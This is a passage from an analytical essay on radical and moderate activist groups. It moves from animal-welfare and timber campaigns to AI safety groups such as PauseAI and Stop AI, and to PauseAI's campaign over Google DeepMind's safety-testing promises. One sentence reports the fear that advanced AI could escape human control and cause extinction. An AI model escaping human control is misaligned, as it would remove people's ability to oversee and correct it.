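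The Animal Rights Militia's attacks on two McDonald's outlets in 2004 are weaker evidence of a radical flank effect than they may appear. Baron and colleagues say that the militia's existence made PETA a more attractive partner. PETA's founder, Ingrid Newkirk, told Conner and Epstein that the Animal Liberation Front made her own organisation seem less threatening. But McDonald's had been working with PETA for about four years before the attacks, and these accounts don't show that it conceded more afterwards.

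### Cage-free campaigns

PETA combined provocative tactics with demands that companies could meet, and some newer groups take this further. *The Radical Welfarists vs. the Moderate Abolitionists*, an essay by a former organiser with the animal-rights network Direct Action Everywhere, describes one of them, the International Council for Animal Welfare. Its activists occupy corporate offices, disrupt board meetings and shout down shoppers to get companies to stop using eggs from caged hens, a modest demand compared with ending animal farming. The council's founder started it because she thought the welfare movement had drifted away from radical tactics.

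Some abolitionists object to this combination. The essay reports one abolitionist's view that radical tactics should be kept for radical demands, and that training activists to take drastic action for a small reform is harmful. Others fear that better cages will make the public complacent about eating animals.

The essay's author once shared that fear but came to support cage-free campaigns, at first for an economic reason. Cage-free eggs cost more to produce, which should reduce either demand or the industry's profits. Later the author helped conduct hundreds of hours of interviews and focus groups with meat eaters. Most sorted animals into categories such as pets and food, and saw no contradiction in treating them differently. On this view, a campaign against greyhound racing does little for chickens, but to support even a small reform for hens, people have to take a farmed animal's interests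 seriously. In California, 7.5 million people voted for Proposition 12, which banned the sale of products from cruelly confined hens and pigs. The author guesses that at least 7 million of them had never before acted on concern for farmed animals.

That figure is a guess, and the vote is also compatible with the complacency argument, since someone who has voted for better cages may feel that the problem is solved. To find out, researchers would have to track whether these voters later ate fewer eggs or supported stronger laws.

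The essay also argues that disruption works best for causes the public already supports. Many people dislike battery cages once they see them, so they may forgive a noisy protest against them, but smashing windows on behalf of shrimp would only attract scorn. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical tactics helped moderates most when paired with modest demands, though this difference may have been due to chance. The radical group itself became less popular, but that matters less if it cares more about getting a company to sign an agreement than about being liked by the public.

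However, companies may not keep the pledges they sign. Activists from Animal Equality, another advocacy group, chained themselves outside a supermarket that had gone back on its cage-free commitment. A pledge that takes years to carry out gives the company time to reconsider, so campaigners have to maintain the threat of protest after winning it.

### Rival standards for timber

In the Staples and McDonald's cases, activists could judge for themselves whether the company had done enough. Companies may instead seek approval from an organisation that asks for less. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, certifies well-managed forests and divides voting power equally among environmental, social and economic interests. Several NGOs helped to set up the American timber industry's alternative, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which gave companies another label to choose.

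As a hypothetical example, suppose the strict standard would cost a company 25, the lenient one would cost it 10, and a campaign would cost it 30. If campaigners accept either label, the company picks the lenient one and spends only 10 on changing its practices. If they accept only the strict label, the lenient one would cost the company 40, including the campaign, so it adopts the strict one for 25. In the first case, an NGO that endorses the lenient standard reduces the company's spending on better practices by 15.

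But if meeting the strict standard would cost another company 45, that company would rather endure the campaign. With the lenient standard, it makes a change of 10 instead of none. Whether adding a lenient standard does more good than harm therefore depends on how many companies would have met the strict one.

Companies in concentrated industries may band together to regulate themselves, according to class notes from MIT OpenCourseWare on a study by Sasser. Where there are many competitors, a company may prefer an outside certifier to stand out. The Fair Labor Association, which clothing and footwear companies set up with moderate NGOs during the campaign against sweatshops, followed the timber industry's pattern. Baron and colleagues point out that the trade unions behind the radical groups could gain from both the association and those groups' own victories.

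### Do moderates sell out the campaign?

Paul Watson, who left Greenpeace and founded the more militant Sea Shepherd, called his former colleagues "the Avon ladies of the environmental movement". The serious criticism behind the insult is that a moderate group can improve a company's reputation and relieve it from protest in return for very little. A Friends of the Earth campaigner, quoted in an article reposted by IATP, worried that companies would use the group to "greenwash" their reputations and that it would get bogged down in negotiations.

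Some companies do negotiate to gain time. Dezenhall Resources, a public relations firm, advertises a case in which it recommended talks with activists "to buy time" while its client worked on more permanent solutions. The boycott ended within ten months. The activists became the client's partners and agreed to negotiate over its other practices in future rather than launch public boycotts. This is marketing, and the client is anonymous, but the firm is boasting of what the critics fear. The activists did get the client to promote new ways of harvesting wood, but they gave up public boycotts, their means of pressing for more.

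Hoffman warns that environmental groups can become dependent on corporate benefactors. He compared 69 of the largest American groups and found that those with business ties had average budgets of $24.3 million, against $7.6 million for the rest, though large groups may simply attract more partners. But Nicholas Switanek, whose research Conner and Epstein describe, classified more than 12,000 environmental organisations and found that between 1999 and 2006, more of the pragmatic ones failed than of those that refused to work with companies. He suspects that people join environmental groups partly to set themselves apart from the mainstream. If he is right, a group that appears to have sold out will lose supporters even if its agreement was a good one.

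Greenpeace adopted a less confrontational style towards companies in the mid-1990s. Members and employees objected, and its reputation suffered. According to Hoffman, it restored its image in 1995 by boarding the Brent Spar oil installation in front of the media.

Moderates reply that a partial gain is better than none, and that they can increase it later. The Nature Conservancy's chief executive told Conner and Epstein that he admired the purity of one of his critics, "but on the other hand, it's rare you get much out of it". The case histories support this reply only if outsiders can check the company's promise, as Trillium did with Staples' recycled paper, and the group can walk away, as PETA did in 2009 and Greenpeace briefly did in 2015. Under an agreement like the one Dezenhall describes, the group can't walk away.

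RAN and Staples disagreed about whether to reward APP before or after independent verification. APP told PrintWeek that returning customers reassured it that it was on the right path. Rewarding a company early may help the managers who argued for reform to win over their colleagues, but it removes much of the pressure that produced the promise. APP had broken earlier commitments, which supports RAN's preference for waiting. No case can settle the larger dispute, because nobody knows what the companies would have conceded if every group had held out.

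### Was the division of labour planned?

Earth First comes closest to a planned radical flank. In a 1982 essay that Benac quotes, its co-founder Dave Foreman assigned a role to each part of the environmental movement. Conservative groups would keep taking companies' money but become slightly more militant, lobbyists would compromise a little less, and Earth First would be the "real extremists". He wanted to make the large organisations more effective rather than replace them.

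Foreman could plan these roles but not enforce them, and the public did not always notice them. The planned contrast could not help moderates when outsiders didn't see it. In 1992 activists from RAN, Earth First and Greenpeace blocked the gates of Paramount Studios with barrels of concrete painted as tree stumps. Benac says that an observer would have struggled to tell which activist belonged to which group, and that people often lumped even the Sierra Club in with the radicals.

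North American groups agreed on a different plan for the paper industry soon after Staples' 2002 announcement. A Greenpeace campaigner quoted in NRDC's *Environmentalists Release Common Vision for Transforming Paper Industry* said the groups would work with progressive companies and single out unwilling ones for scrutiny. Under this plan, any group could cooperate with some companies while confronting others.

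| Case | Who threatened | Who negotiated | Did the deal stop the confrontation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staples, 2000–2002 | Coalition led by Dogwood Alliance and ForestEthics | The same two groups | Yes, that campaign ended |
| Staples and APP, 2014 | RAN, after earlier campaigns by Greenpeace too | Greenpeace | No, RAN protested against the decision |
| Citigroup, to 2004 | RAN | RAN, after banks had written their own standard | The banks' standard did not, RAN's settlement did |
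| McDonald's, to 2009 | PETA, and separately the Animal Rights Militia | PETA | PETA's for nine years, the militia's not at all |

In three of these four cases, the group that reached the agreement had also made the threat. Separate groups held the two roles at the same time only in the 2014 episode, and even then Greenpeace had campaigned against APP until shortly before. RAN and Greenpeace had endorsed the same targets for APP, but nothing indicates that they had agreed on who would protest and who would monitor. The bargaining model's division into two specialists is therefore a simplification, because groups more often change roles during a dispute than keep to one.

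Who claimed credit also varied from case to case. Staples presented its 2002 policy as proof of its environmental leadership and didn't mention the 600 protests that campaigners put at the centre of their account. Trillium said investors had played a part. Greenpeace told its supporters that they had persuaded APP to stop clearing rainforest, but left out RAN's work on the fashion brands. The sociologist Doug McAdam told Conner and Epstein that the radical students of the civil rights movement knew they weren't getting the credit they deserved for Martin Luther King's successes, and accepted this for the sake of the movement. It is hard to say how common such restraint is, because groups that keep quiet about their role leave historians little evidence of it.

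### Why famous victories mislead

RAN appears in so many of these cases partly because it won and partly because people wrote about it. Benac's history began with interviews with RAN's founders and veterans, who are well placed to explain their victories but less likely to dwell on campaigns that failed. Scholars also reuse each other's examples. Baron (2016) used RAN's campaign against Citigroup to illustrate private politics in *Strategy beyond Markets*, and his paper with Neale and Rao used the same campaign that year.

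A collection of victories can't show that combining the two kinds of group works, even if both appear in most of them. Suppose both kinds are present in 60 per cent of all campaigns, and this makes no difference to the result. A historian who studied ten famous victories would still expect to find both in about six of them, and could easily conclude that the combination was why those campaigns succeeded. Studying the failures too would expose the mistake, because both kinds would also be present in 60 per cent of those.

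Retelling can also make events seem tidier than they were, as may have happened when accounts of the Staples campaign began to include the EDF. OfficeMax might be a more useful case to study. Like Staples, it sold paper in the United States and came under pressure to adopt a forest policy after its competitor did, but three years later Trillium found that it still had none.

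## The groups around AI developers: roles, splits and funding

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also face several kinds of activist group at once. Some groups test the companies' models, and others block the entrances to their offices. Many fear that AI far more capable than people could escape human control and even cause human extinction. The field that works on this problem is called AI safety. Many of its campaigners, including some who protest outside company offices, mainly want governments to impose binding rules on all developers, so much of their work is public politics rather than private politics.

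### Who does what

Evaluators, which test models for dangerous abilities, are the most cooperative groups. METR, an American non-profit, is one, and Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work for the government. Developers largely decide who may test a model before its release, so an evaluator that joined a protest at a developer's offices would risk losing access. Other people work on safety as employees of the developers. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, calls this approach the "inside game" and also applies the term to sympathetic officials and think-tank staff.

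The Midas Project, a watchdog, tracks AI companies' safety promises and publicises those they change or break. That makes it confrontational, although asking a company to keep its word is a moderate demand. ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture, makes a radical demand, a ban on superintelligent AI, but uses conventional tactics. It organises no demonstrations, and according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, its most notable achievement by late 2025 was getting British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on the risk of extinction.

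PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants a binding international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with three employees, led by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist. Stop AI, founded in 2024, practises civil disobedience.

| Group | Main target | Most confrontational tactic |
|---|---|---|
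| METR and other evaluators | Developers | Publishing unwelcome findings |
| ControlAI | Legislators | Advertising campaigns |
| The Midas Project | Developers | Exposing broken promises |
| PauseAI | Governments | Lawful protest |
| PauseAI US | Congress and developers | Lawful protest, and public criticism of people who work for developers |
| Stop AI | Developers | Blockades and other illegal but non-violent action |

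Newer groups have joined them. Pull The Plug's *About Us* page describes a non-violent British movement that wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. In November 2026 the researcher Katja Grace proposed Firebell, a membership group for spreading alarm. Members would endorse a statement that AI is a dire threat and then "make noise", with actual bells outside developers' offices if they liked (Grace 2026, *Memo*). The Pro-Human AI Coalition brings together more than 50 organisations. One of its founders, Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose open letter of March 2023 inspired PauseAI's demand. Many local groups also oppose data centres, usually for environmental reasons rather than fear of extinction.

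### How PauseAI and Stop AI came apart

PauseAI and Stop AI want similar things but disagree about breaking the law. According to PauseAI, as quoted in Transformer, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. The groups' later actions fit PauseAI's account. PauseAI stayed within the law, while three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, had been arrested by February 2025 for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

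Stop AI also verbally attacked other critics of AI development. One of its protesters interrupted a conference of effective altruists, whose movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and provides much of AI safety's funding. The protester called one of the speakers a murderer. That speaker chairs a trust that helps oversee Anthropic. On social media, the group criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent campaigner against the AI race.

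In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat from someone linked to Stop AI. The group said a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence, tried to buy weapons and assaulted another member. It denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. PauseAI US added that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded". But Transformer found that PauseAI had organised a protest in 2024 with the man Stop AI named, so critics could still link the two groups.

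In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, hired the podcaster John Sherman as director of public engagement. It quickly parted with him when it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks of AI.

### PauseAI's account of its own role

PauseAI described its place among these groups in a June 2026 fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and Maxime Fournes, who has led the organisation since December 2025. The appeal uses a scheme from the activist and strategist Bill Moyer, who argued that lasting movements need four roles and tend to stall when one is missing or crowds out the rest.

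| Moyer's role | What it involves | PauseAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Making concern about the problem normal and respectable | Science communicators, and experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio |
| Change agent | Organising citizens and winning over the majority | PauseAI |
| Reformer | Briefing politicians and drafting policy | ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
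| Rebel | Forcing the issue onto the agenda through defiance | Groups that draw on general hostility to AI |

Da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI's protests show how many ordinary people care and how serious they are, rather than express defiance of the establishment. Many people would take the group for a rebel because it holds protests. Da Rui and Fournes think the difference matters more as parts of the industry try to portray opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants. If a group that organises citizens looked like a rebel, respectable people would find it harder to voice the same concern.

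Da Rui and Fournes argue for organising citizens because a politician can agree with them and still do nothing. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, said she shared its position but asked for more public support. ControlAI can give such a politician good arguments, but only voters can make it politically safe to act on them. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought political leaders respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They don't mind if many supporters write clumsy letters, because the letters still show numbers and commitment, and politicians can get the arguments from briefings.

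None of the examples in PauseAI's scheme negotiates with a developer. An evaluator might count as a reformer, but the scheme's reformers deal with policymakers, and PauseAI values company researchers mainly for the signal they send if they resign over safety. PauseAI therefore uses protest to help lobbyists influence legislators, not to win cooperative groups a better offer from firms. Protest seems to have helped formal objectors to dams in a similar way where regulators had wide discretion.

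Moyer's scheme also requires rebels, but PauseAI refuses to work with any it expects to encourage violence or undermine its aims. If he is right, PauseAI may benefit from people whose methods it condemns. Condemning them could increase the benefit, since the moderate climate activists in the Austrian experiment gained support by distancing themselves from radical ones. In practice the roles overlap. For example, PauseAI's German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, which is a reformer's job under the scheme.

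### Paying for the protest groups

PauseAI says it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, or about $200,000 a year, and has national groups in more than 15 countries. FLI spent $17 million in 2024, and Fournes puts ControlAI's budget at roughly ten times PauseAI's. In June 2026, PauseAI expected to run out of money in October.

| Annual budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | The executive team and two training conferences a year |
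| About $1 million | A policy director, a fundraiser and two more regional organisers, with new chapters in Asia |
| About $3.5 million | Five regional organisers, public affairs staff in places such as Britain and the EU, and PauseAI's first paid campaigns |

Even the lowest figure, which PauseAI calls survival, is 50 per cent more than its average annual spending. Fournes is more than 80 per cent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. About 200 people apply to volunteer every month, which PauseAI says is more than it can absorb, and this supports the claim that a lack of money is holding it back. But its largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew only about 300 people, and PauseAI describes it as the largest on AI safety to that date, so a lack of organisers may not be the only limit.

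It is unclear whether PauseAI raised enough to continue at the same level after October. On 25 November, in the roundup *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) still described grassroots groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety, and wanted new money within weeks rather than months. The roundup is partly a joint appeal, since Vael Gates founded one such group and the organisations wrote most of their own entries.

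Election campaigns have attracted far more money. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported in October that pro-safety political action committees had become major funders. Leading the Future, a rival committee that started with more than $100 million to oppose regulation, had reported no new donations in the previous quarter. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which works against Leading the Future. Other supporters of regulation protest against Anthropic. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* opens with a rally outside Anthropic's office in March 2026.

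Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that PauseAI might take money from better uses, a risk they call crowding out. If PauseAI raised $1 million, and donors would otherwise have given $700,000 of it to other AI safety groups, the cause would gain only $300,000 in funding. PauseAI would then help the cause only if it achieved more with its $1 million than the other groups would have achieved with their $700,000. Nobody can observe what donors would have done, so PauseAI proposes to watch for indirect signs, such as raising money from the same donors as other valuable work, achieving less per dollar as it grows, and hearing from trusted advisers that something better needs the money more. It says it would then scale back, hand over work or merge with another group. That promise is sensible, but any organisation would find it hard to keep because its staff would have to conclude that their own jobs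 should end.

The comments under the appeal show a small but unusually direct example of competition for a donor. One reader was interested in PauseAI US because it is an American charity and so could receive money from an account he had set aside for giving. The group's development director joined the discussion and offered to talk to him. The reader also saw Elmore's hostility to working for Anthropic as an advantage, because he wanted to support groups that Anthropic's newly rich employees were unlikely to fund and thought PauseAI US was one. Confrontation can therefore reduce crowding out by attracting donors whose gifts would not duplicate what others give.

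### Would a mass movement damage the moderates?

Anton Leicht's essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) makes the best-developed case against organising the public. He argues that few people know much about AI safety, so the most visible activists will define it for everyone else, and opponents will use the activists' mistakes against researchers and policy groups. He accepts that a radical flank can help moderates, but only if the public sees the two as clearly distinct, which he thinks is very unlikely when the movement and the policy organisations share funding sources. He also objects that MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had begun to steer young people towards movement-building.

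Leicht thinks organised support may also be worth less than spontaneous support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. He attributes the vote partly to the belief that opposition to the ban was genuine, and notes that PauseAI's part in it was tiny compared with the campaign led by the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. If AI safety donors had visibly built that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as manufactured.

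He also expects a movement to get stuck on outdated demands. The technology changes quickly, and a demand to stop at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would already have been unworkable by the time he wrote. Supporters who joined to win one demand may see changing it as betrayal, or drift towards grievances that are easier to campaign on, such as hostility to large companies. He would rather fund narrow groups that can credibly speak for one constituency, and cites Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

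His point about money fits some groups better than others. He described the push for a movement as well funded, but PauseAI's accounts contradict this. ControlAI has publicly criticised Coefficient Giving, the field's main funder. Shared funding is common elsewhere, though, even among publications that cover the subject. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that FLI funds its publisher.

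Outsiders rarely study budgets. They notice names and joint appearances, and on these Leicht has more support. A reader of PauseAI's appeal warned that as long as PauseAI and PauseAI US shared a name, people would credit or blame each for the other's actions, whatever their legal status. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists PauseAI, ControlAI and FLI as endorsers alongside trade unions, which helps build a coalition but makes the groups harder to tell apart. However, Fournes says Bengio deliberately keeps some distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect a middle position. Stop AI's insults have also made its separation from effective altruists clear to people who follow the field, though probably not to the wider public.

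Those who favour a movement argue that a radical flank can help even when people dislike it. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, the organisation behind the survey on Just Stop Oil, told Transformer that such a group can draw attention to an issue and benefit everyone working on it, although violence can tarnish the whole movement. Her example is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads and later said its direct action had failed. Social Change Lab credits the group with drawing much more attention to home insulation, after which moderate groups made progress and policy changed. Energy prices also rose steeply at the time, which would have made insulation more attractive even without the roadblocks.

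A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, said that PauseAI's French chapter had publicly challenged the claims of Luc Julia, a prominent sceptic about AI risk, something an organisation like CeSIA would have found difficult to do. This is a division of labour in public debate, not in winning concessions from a company.

Leicht's opponents also say that politicians need to see public demand. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, writes that large majorities already want more careful development but don't yet treat it as extremely important. Politicians particularly fear blame for a disaster they were warned about, and Wiblin thinks the public probably has more influence than the AI companies. The CeSIA commenter was less sure, because the American government had banned Fable, one of Anthropic's models, without visible public pressure. Fournes answered that a decision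 one administration makes overnight can be reversed just as quickly unless voters support it.

Grace takes almost the opposite view to Leicht on the danger of bad policy. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that too little regulation would be vastly worse than too much, and that badly designed rules would often just slow AI down, which she wants anyway. Her argument answers Leicht only for people who share her estimate of the danger from AI. It also doesn't cover rules that look strict but achieve nothing, which are among the results he fears most.

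PauseAI relies on its single demand to guard against drift. Fournes thinks a movement built around a precise request is harder to capture, and local chapters use the name under a licence that the central organisation can withdraw. Yet a director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of its new members care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. Its leaders respond by steering conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction. That may work while a few experienced volunteers do most of the talking, but it would become harder in the mass movement PauseAI wants.

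Much of the disagreement depends on what would happen if AI safety donors did not fund public organising. The CeSIA commenter expects a public movement on AI anyway, perhaps about jobs or copyright, and would prefer one that cares about catastrophe. If that is right, Leicht's advice would protect the moderates' reputation only by leaving the movement to others. But if public support would have grown on its own and stayed friendly to safety policy, organising it risks losing that support for little gain.

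### The case for working as a moderate

Some people in AI safety prefer to seek small changes that a developer might accept, and argue that this keeps them better informed. To propose a safeguard, they must learn how the company works, what the measure would cost and who could approve it. Knowledgeable staff will quickly tell them if the proposal rests on a mistake, whereas a campaigner who addresses the public can repeat a weak argument for years without losing an ally.

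PauseAI volunteers dispute the contrast, citing their campaign over Google DeepMind's testing commitments, which dealt with one company's specific promises. But at least one volunteer concedes that activism has made it harder to have a real conversation with developers' staff.

Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that campaigners should not trust the industry or let it set the narrative, a lesson he took from oil companies' conduct on climate change. Critics of the inside game also worry about "safetywashing", in which a company uses its safety work to look responsible while it builds ever more powerful models. PauseAI US staff defend Elmore's view that working for an AI company is wrong, and one extended this to sales and design staff. A person Elmore had criticised replied that her personal attacks made it hard for others in AI safety to work with the group.

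If the bargaining model is right, moderates face another difficulty. PauseAI is unlikely to stop campaigning against a company that agrees to better tests, so an evaluator can offer a developer little protection from it. As with welfarists and abolitionists, the threat then adds almost nothing to what the cooperative group can obtain. A developer can, however, satisfy a watchdog such as The Midas Project by keeping its promises. The watchdog's pressure should therefore help people negotiating with the company more than a demand for a worldwide pause, even though the pause would be a much larger change.

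### Which harms move people to act

In March 2026 Social Change Lab published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults on what makes people willing to act on AI. Participants read about different harms, and the researchers combined measures of their willingness to act into an index. Environmental harm scored highest at 100, followed by job losses at 58, damage to relationships at 38 and human extinction, the lowest, at 14. The scores are relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people would act. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, though signing takes only a moment.

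The Lab's research is for campaigners and donors who want to turn concern into participation, according to its funding proposal, Manifund's *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*. That aim might lead the Lab to favour results showing that messages work, but it registered its plan in advance, which leaves less room to choose convenient results afterwards.

Extinction also came last in every demographic group in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test with 1,063 respondents. Threats to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise people. Extinction may become more persuasive when people can connect it to something that has already happened. In focus groups described in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), participants needed a real example of harm before catastrophic risks seemed plausible. The example, an episode involving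 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also reminded them of *Terminator* and other films, though this may have been because the script mentioned science fiction.

These results are awkward for groups that exist to prevent human extinction. The harm that motivates people most gives them a reason to oppose a nearby data centre, which a developer can often build elsewhere, but no particular reason to want a treaty. PauseAI has tried to lead people from concern about jobs to concern about catastrophe with a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job".

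Neither message test shows that people make that shift. Da Rui and Fournes say that at an assembly after the London march, people who had come because of present-day harms came to agree on a pause "of their own accord". A participant who supports PauseAI disputed this in the comments. The participant said that people at each table simply listed their worries, that those who mentioned extinction had already believed in the risk before they came, and that the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march.

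## What protest and insider work have obtained from AI developers

No major AI developer has stopped work because of protests. The most plausible gain from protest involves a much smaller demand, that Google publish the safety tests it had already promised to publish.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

At a Seoul summit in May 2024, Google, OpenAI and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders were involved in the assessment. No law enforced these promises. A dispute over them began when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* and TIME give most of the dates.

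| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model, without a safety report |
| 9 April | Google says it tested the model before release, but won't say whether the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took part |
| 16 April | Google publishes an eight-page "model card" with a brief section on safety and no mention of outside testers |
| 28 April | A 17-page update mentions outside testers but doesn't name them |
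| 30 June | PauseAI protests outside Google DeepMind's London office |
| 29 August | PauseAI UK publishes an open letter signed by politicians |
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro and says AISI had early access |

Google first explained the lack of a report by saying that the model was only experimental. Its head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that such releases were limited and that a report would follow when the model was ready for full launch. But Google had just made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

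PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) demands that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for future safety reports, and state which governments and outside groups test each model, and when. PauseAI still wanted a moratorium in the long run, but for now it asked Google only to keep its own promises. It had expected more than 100 people and called the protest its biggest yet.

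Volunteers then emailed their MPs, asking them to sign PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which put the same three demands to DeepMind's chief executive. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported 60 signatories, and the published letter now lists 63. The signatories sit in Westminster and in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and include a former defence secretary, Des Browne.

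Google told TIME that it was keeping its commitments. It also said for the first time that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI, though only after the release, and named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other testers. Google had not answered when reporters asked about AISI in April. PauseAI UK had given TIME the letter before publication, so the campaign probably helped prompt the disclosure. This is the clearest result of the dispute, though it required very little of Google.

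### Did the campaign change how Google tested its next model?

Google said in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that bodies such as AISI had received early access to the new model. AISI therefore saw this flagship model before its release, whereas it had seen the previous one only after release. Google's other practices came closer to PauseAI's demands but did not fully meet them.

| Demand | What Google did with Gemini 3 Pro |
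|---|---|
| Treat any publicly available model as deployed | Published a model card for a "preview" release, as it had in April 2025, with no known change of definition |
| Set a timetable for safety reports | Published its reports in the month of release, with no known timetable for later models |
| Name all testers and give the dates of their tests | Named AISI and three companies, but not the dates |

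Google published its reports faster than before. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out 22 days after the model, while the one for Gemini 3 Pro came out at most 12 days after, and Google's launch announcement already referred readers to it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says it contains more essential information than earlier cards, but the additions it mentions are about training data, distribution and intended uses, not outside testing. In the separate safety report, the chapters on chemical, biological and nuclear risks identify outside testers only as "third party evaluator(s)".

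The order of events fits the view that the campaign worked, but it also fits several other explanations. One is that Google returned to its normal practice. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says that DeepMind had worked with AISI on testing its most capable models since November 2023. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* also describes two years of collaboration. Neither account says whether AISI saw the earlier models before their release. If it usually did, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, and the campaign isn't needed to explain the change in November.

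Google was also negotiating a partnership with the British government, which gave it good reason to cooperate with the government's testers even without protests. In December 2025, less than a month after the launch, the two announced a memorandum in which, according to the UK government, DeepMind promised AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models. The wider partnership covered scientific research, clean energy and public services, and Fortune (2025) reported that officials were already trying out a Gemini-powered tool for converting old planning documents. The letter may still have strengthened the government's position in the negotiations, but no evidence of this has become public.

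European rules may have mattered too. In summer 2025 Google agreed to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for outside evaluation of the most capable models. Google's own tests gave it another reason for caution. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached an "alert threshold" for helping with cyberattacks, which Google sets below the level at which it considers a model dangerous.

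The press had also put pressure on Google before PauseAI did. In April, Fortune (2025) set out the promises that Google appeared to have broken, and Google published its longer safety report later that month, so PauseAI's June protest can't have caused that improvement.

The early access is only weak evidence that the campaign worked, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the campaign had a 30 per cent chance of being effective enough to guarantee early access to the next model, and that Google would otherwise have had a 70 per cent chance of granting it anyway. Learning that Google granted it raises the probability that the campaign was effective only from 30 to 38 per cent. Records of AISI's access to models in 2024 would be much more informative. If AISI had never seen a Gemini model before release, the 70 per cent would be too high and the case for the campaign would be stronger.

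If the campaign did work, it is also unclear which part mattered. Besides the protest at Google's offices, it included a letter that brought in politicians who could vote for binding rules. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that voluntary commitments were failing and that Britain needed "real regulation". Success would therefore have slightly weakened his case, because a law seems less necessary each time Google keeps a promise under pressure.

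### Larger demands and costlier tactics in 2026

The campaign against Google asked a company to keep a promise. Most of the protests in 2026 asked for far more.

| Date | Protest | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | March past the offices of OpenAI and other companies in King's Cross, London | About 300 | PauseAI wanted an international pause |
| 11 July | March from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind in San Francisco | Hundreds | Stop the AI race |
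| 20 October | Rally outside OpenAI in San Francisco | About two dozen | A freeze on development and new federal rules |
| 19 November | Demonstration and blockade at Anthropic's headquarters | More than 100, with at least four arrests | Stop AI |
| From 23 November | Hunger strike outside Anthropic | One main striker | Any one of eight conditions |

Da Rui and Fournes give the London figure. PauseAI organised the march with Pull The Plug, which is more concerned with AI's existing harms, so not all the marchers wanted a pause. Hunter's photographs in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (2026) show a crowd carrying banners against the AI race and for a pause.

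The small October rally was one of many held that day. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that activists gathered in 50 American cities and on college campuses. The organiser was Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders had launched in August. Some of the signs in San Francisco were about data centres' water use, a concern OpenAI could address without slowing its research.

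Protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, to remind people that the company had itself warned of catastrophe before going public, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026). Most had left by the afternoon, when police arrested at least four people, including Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors.

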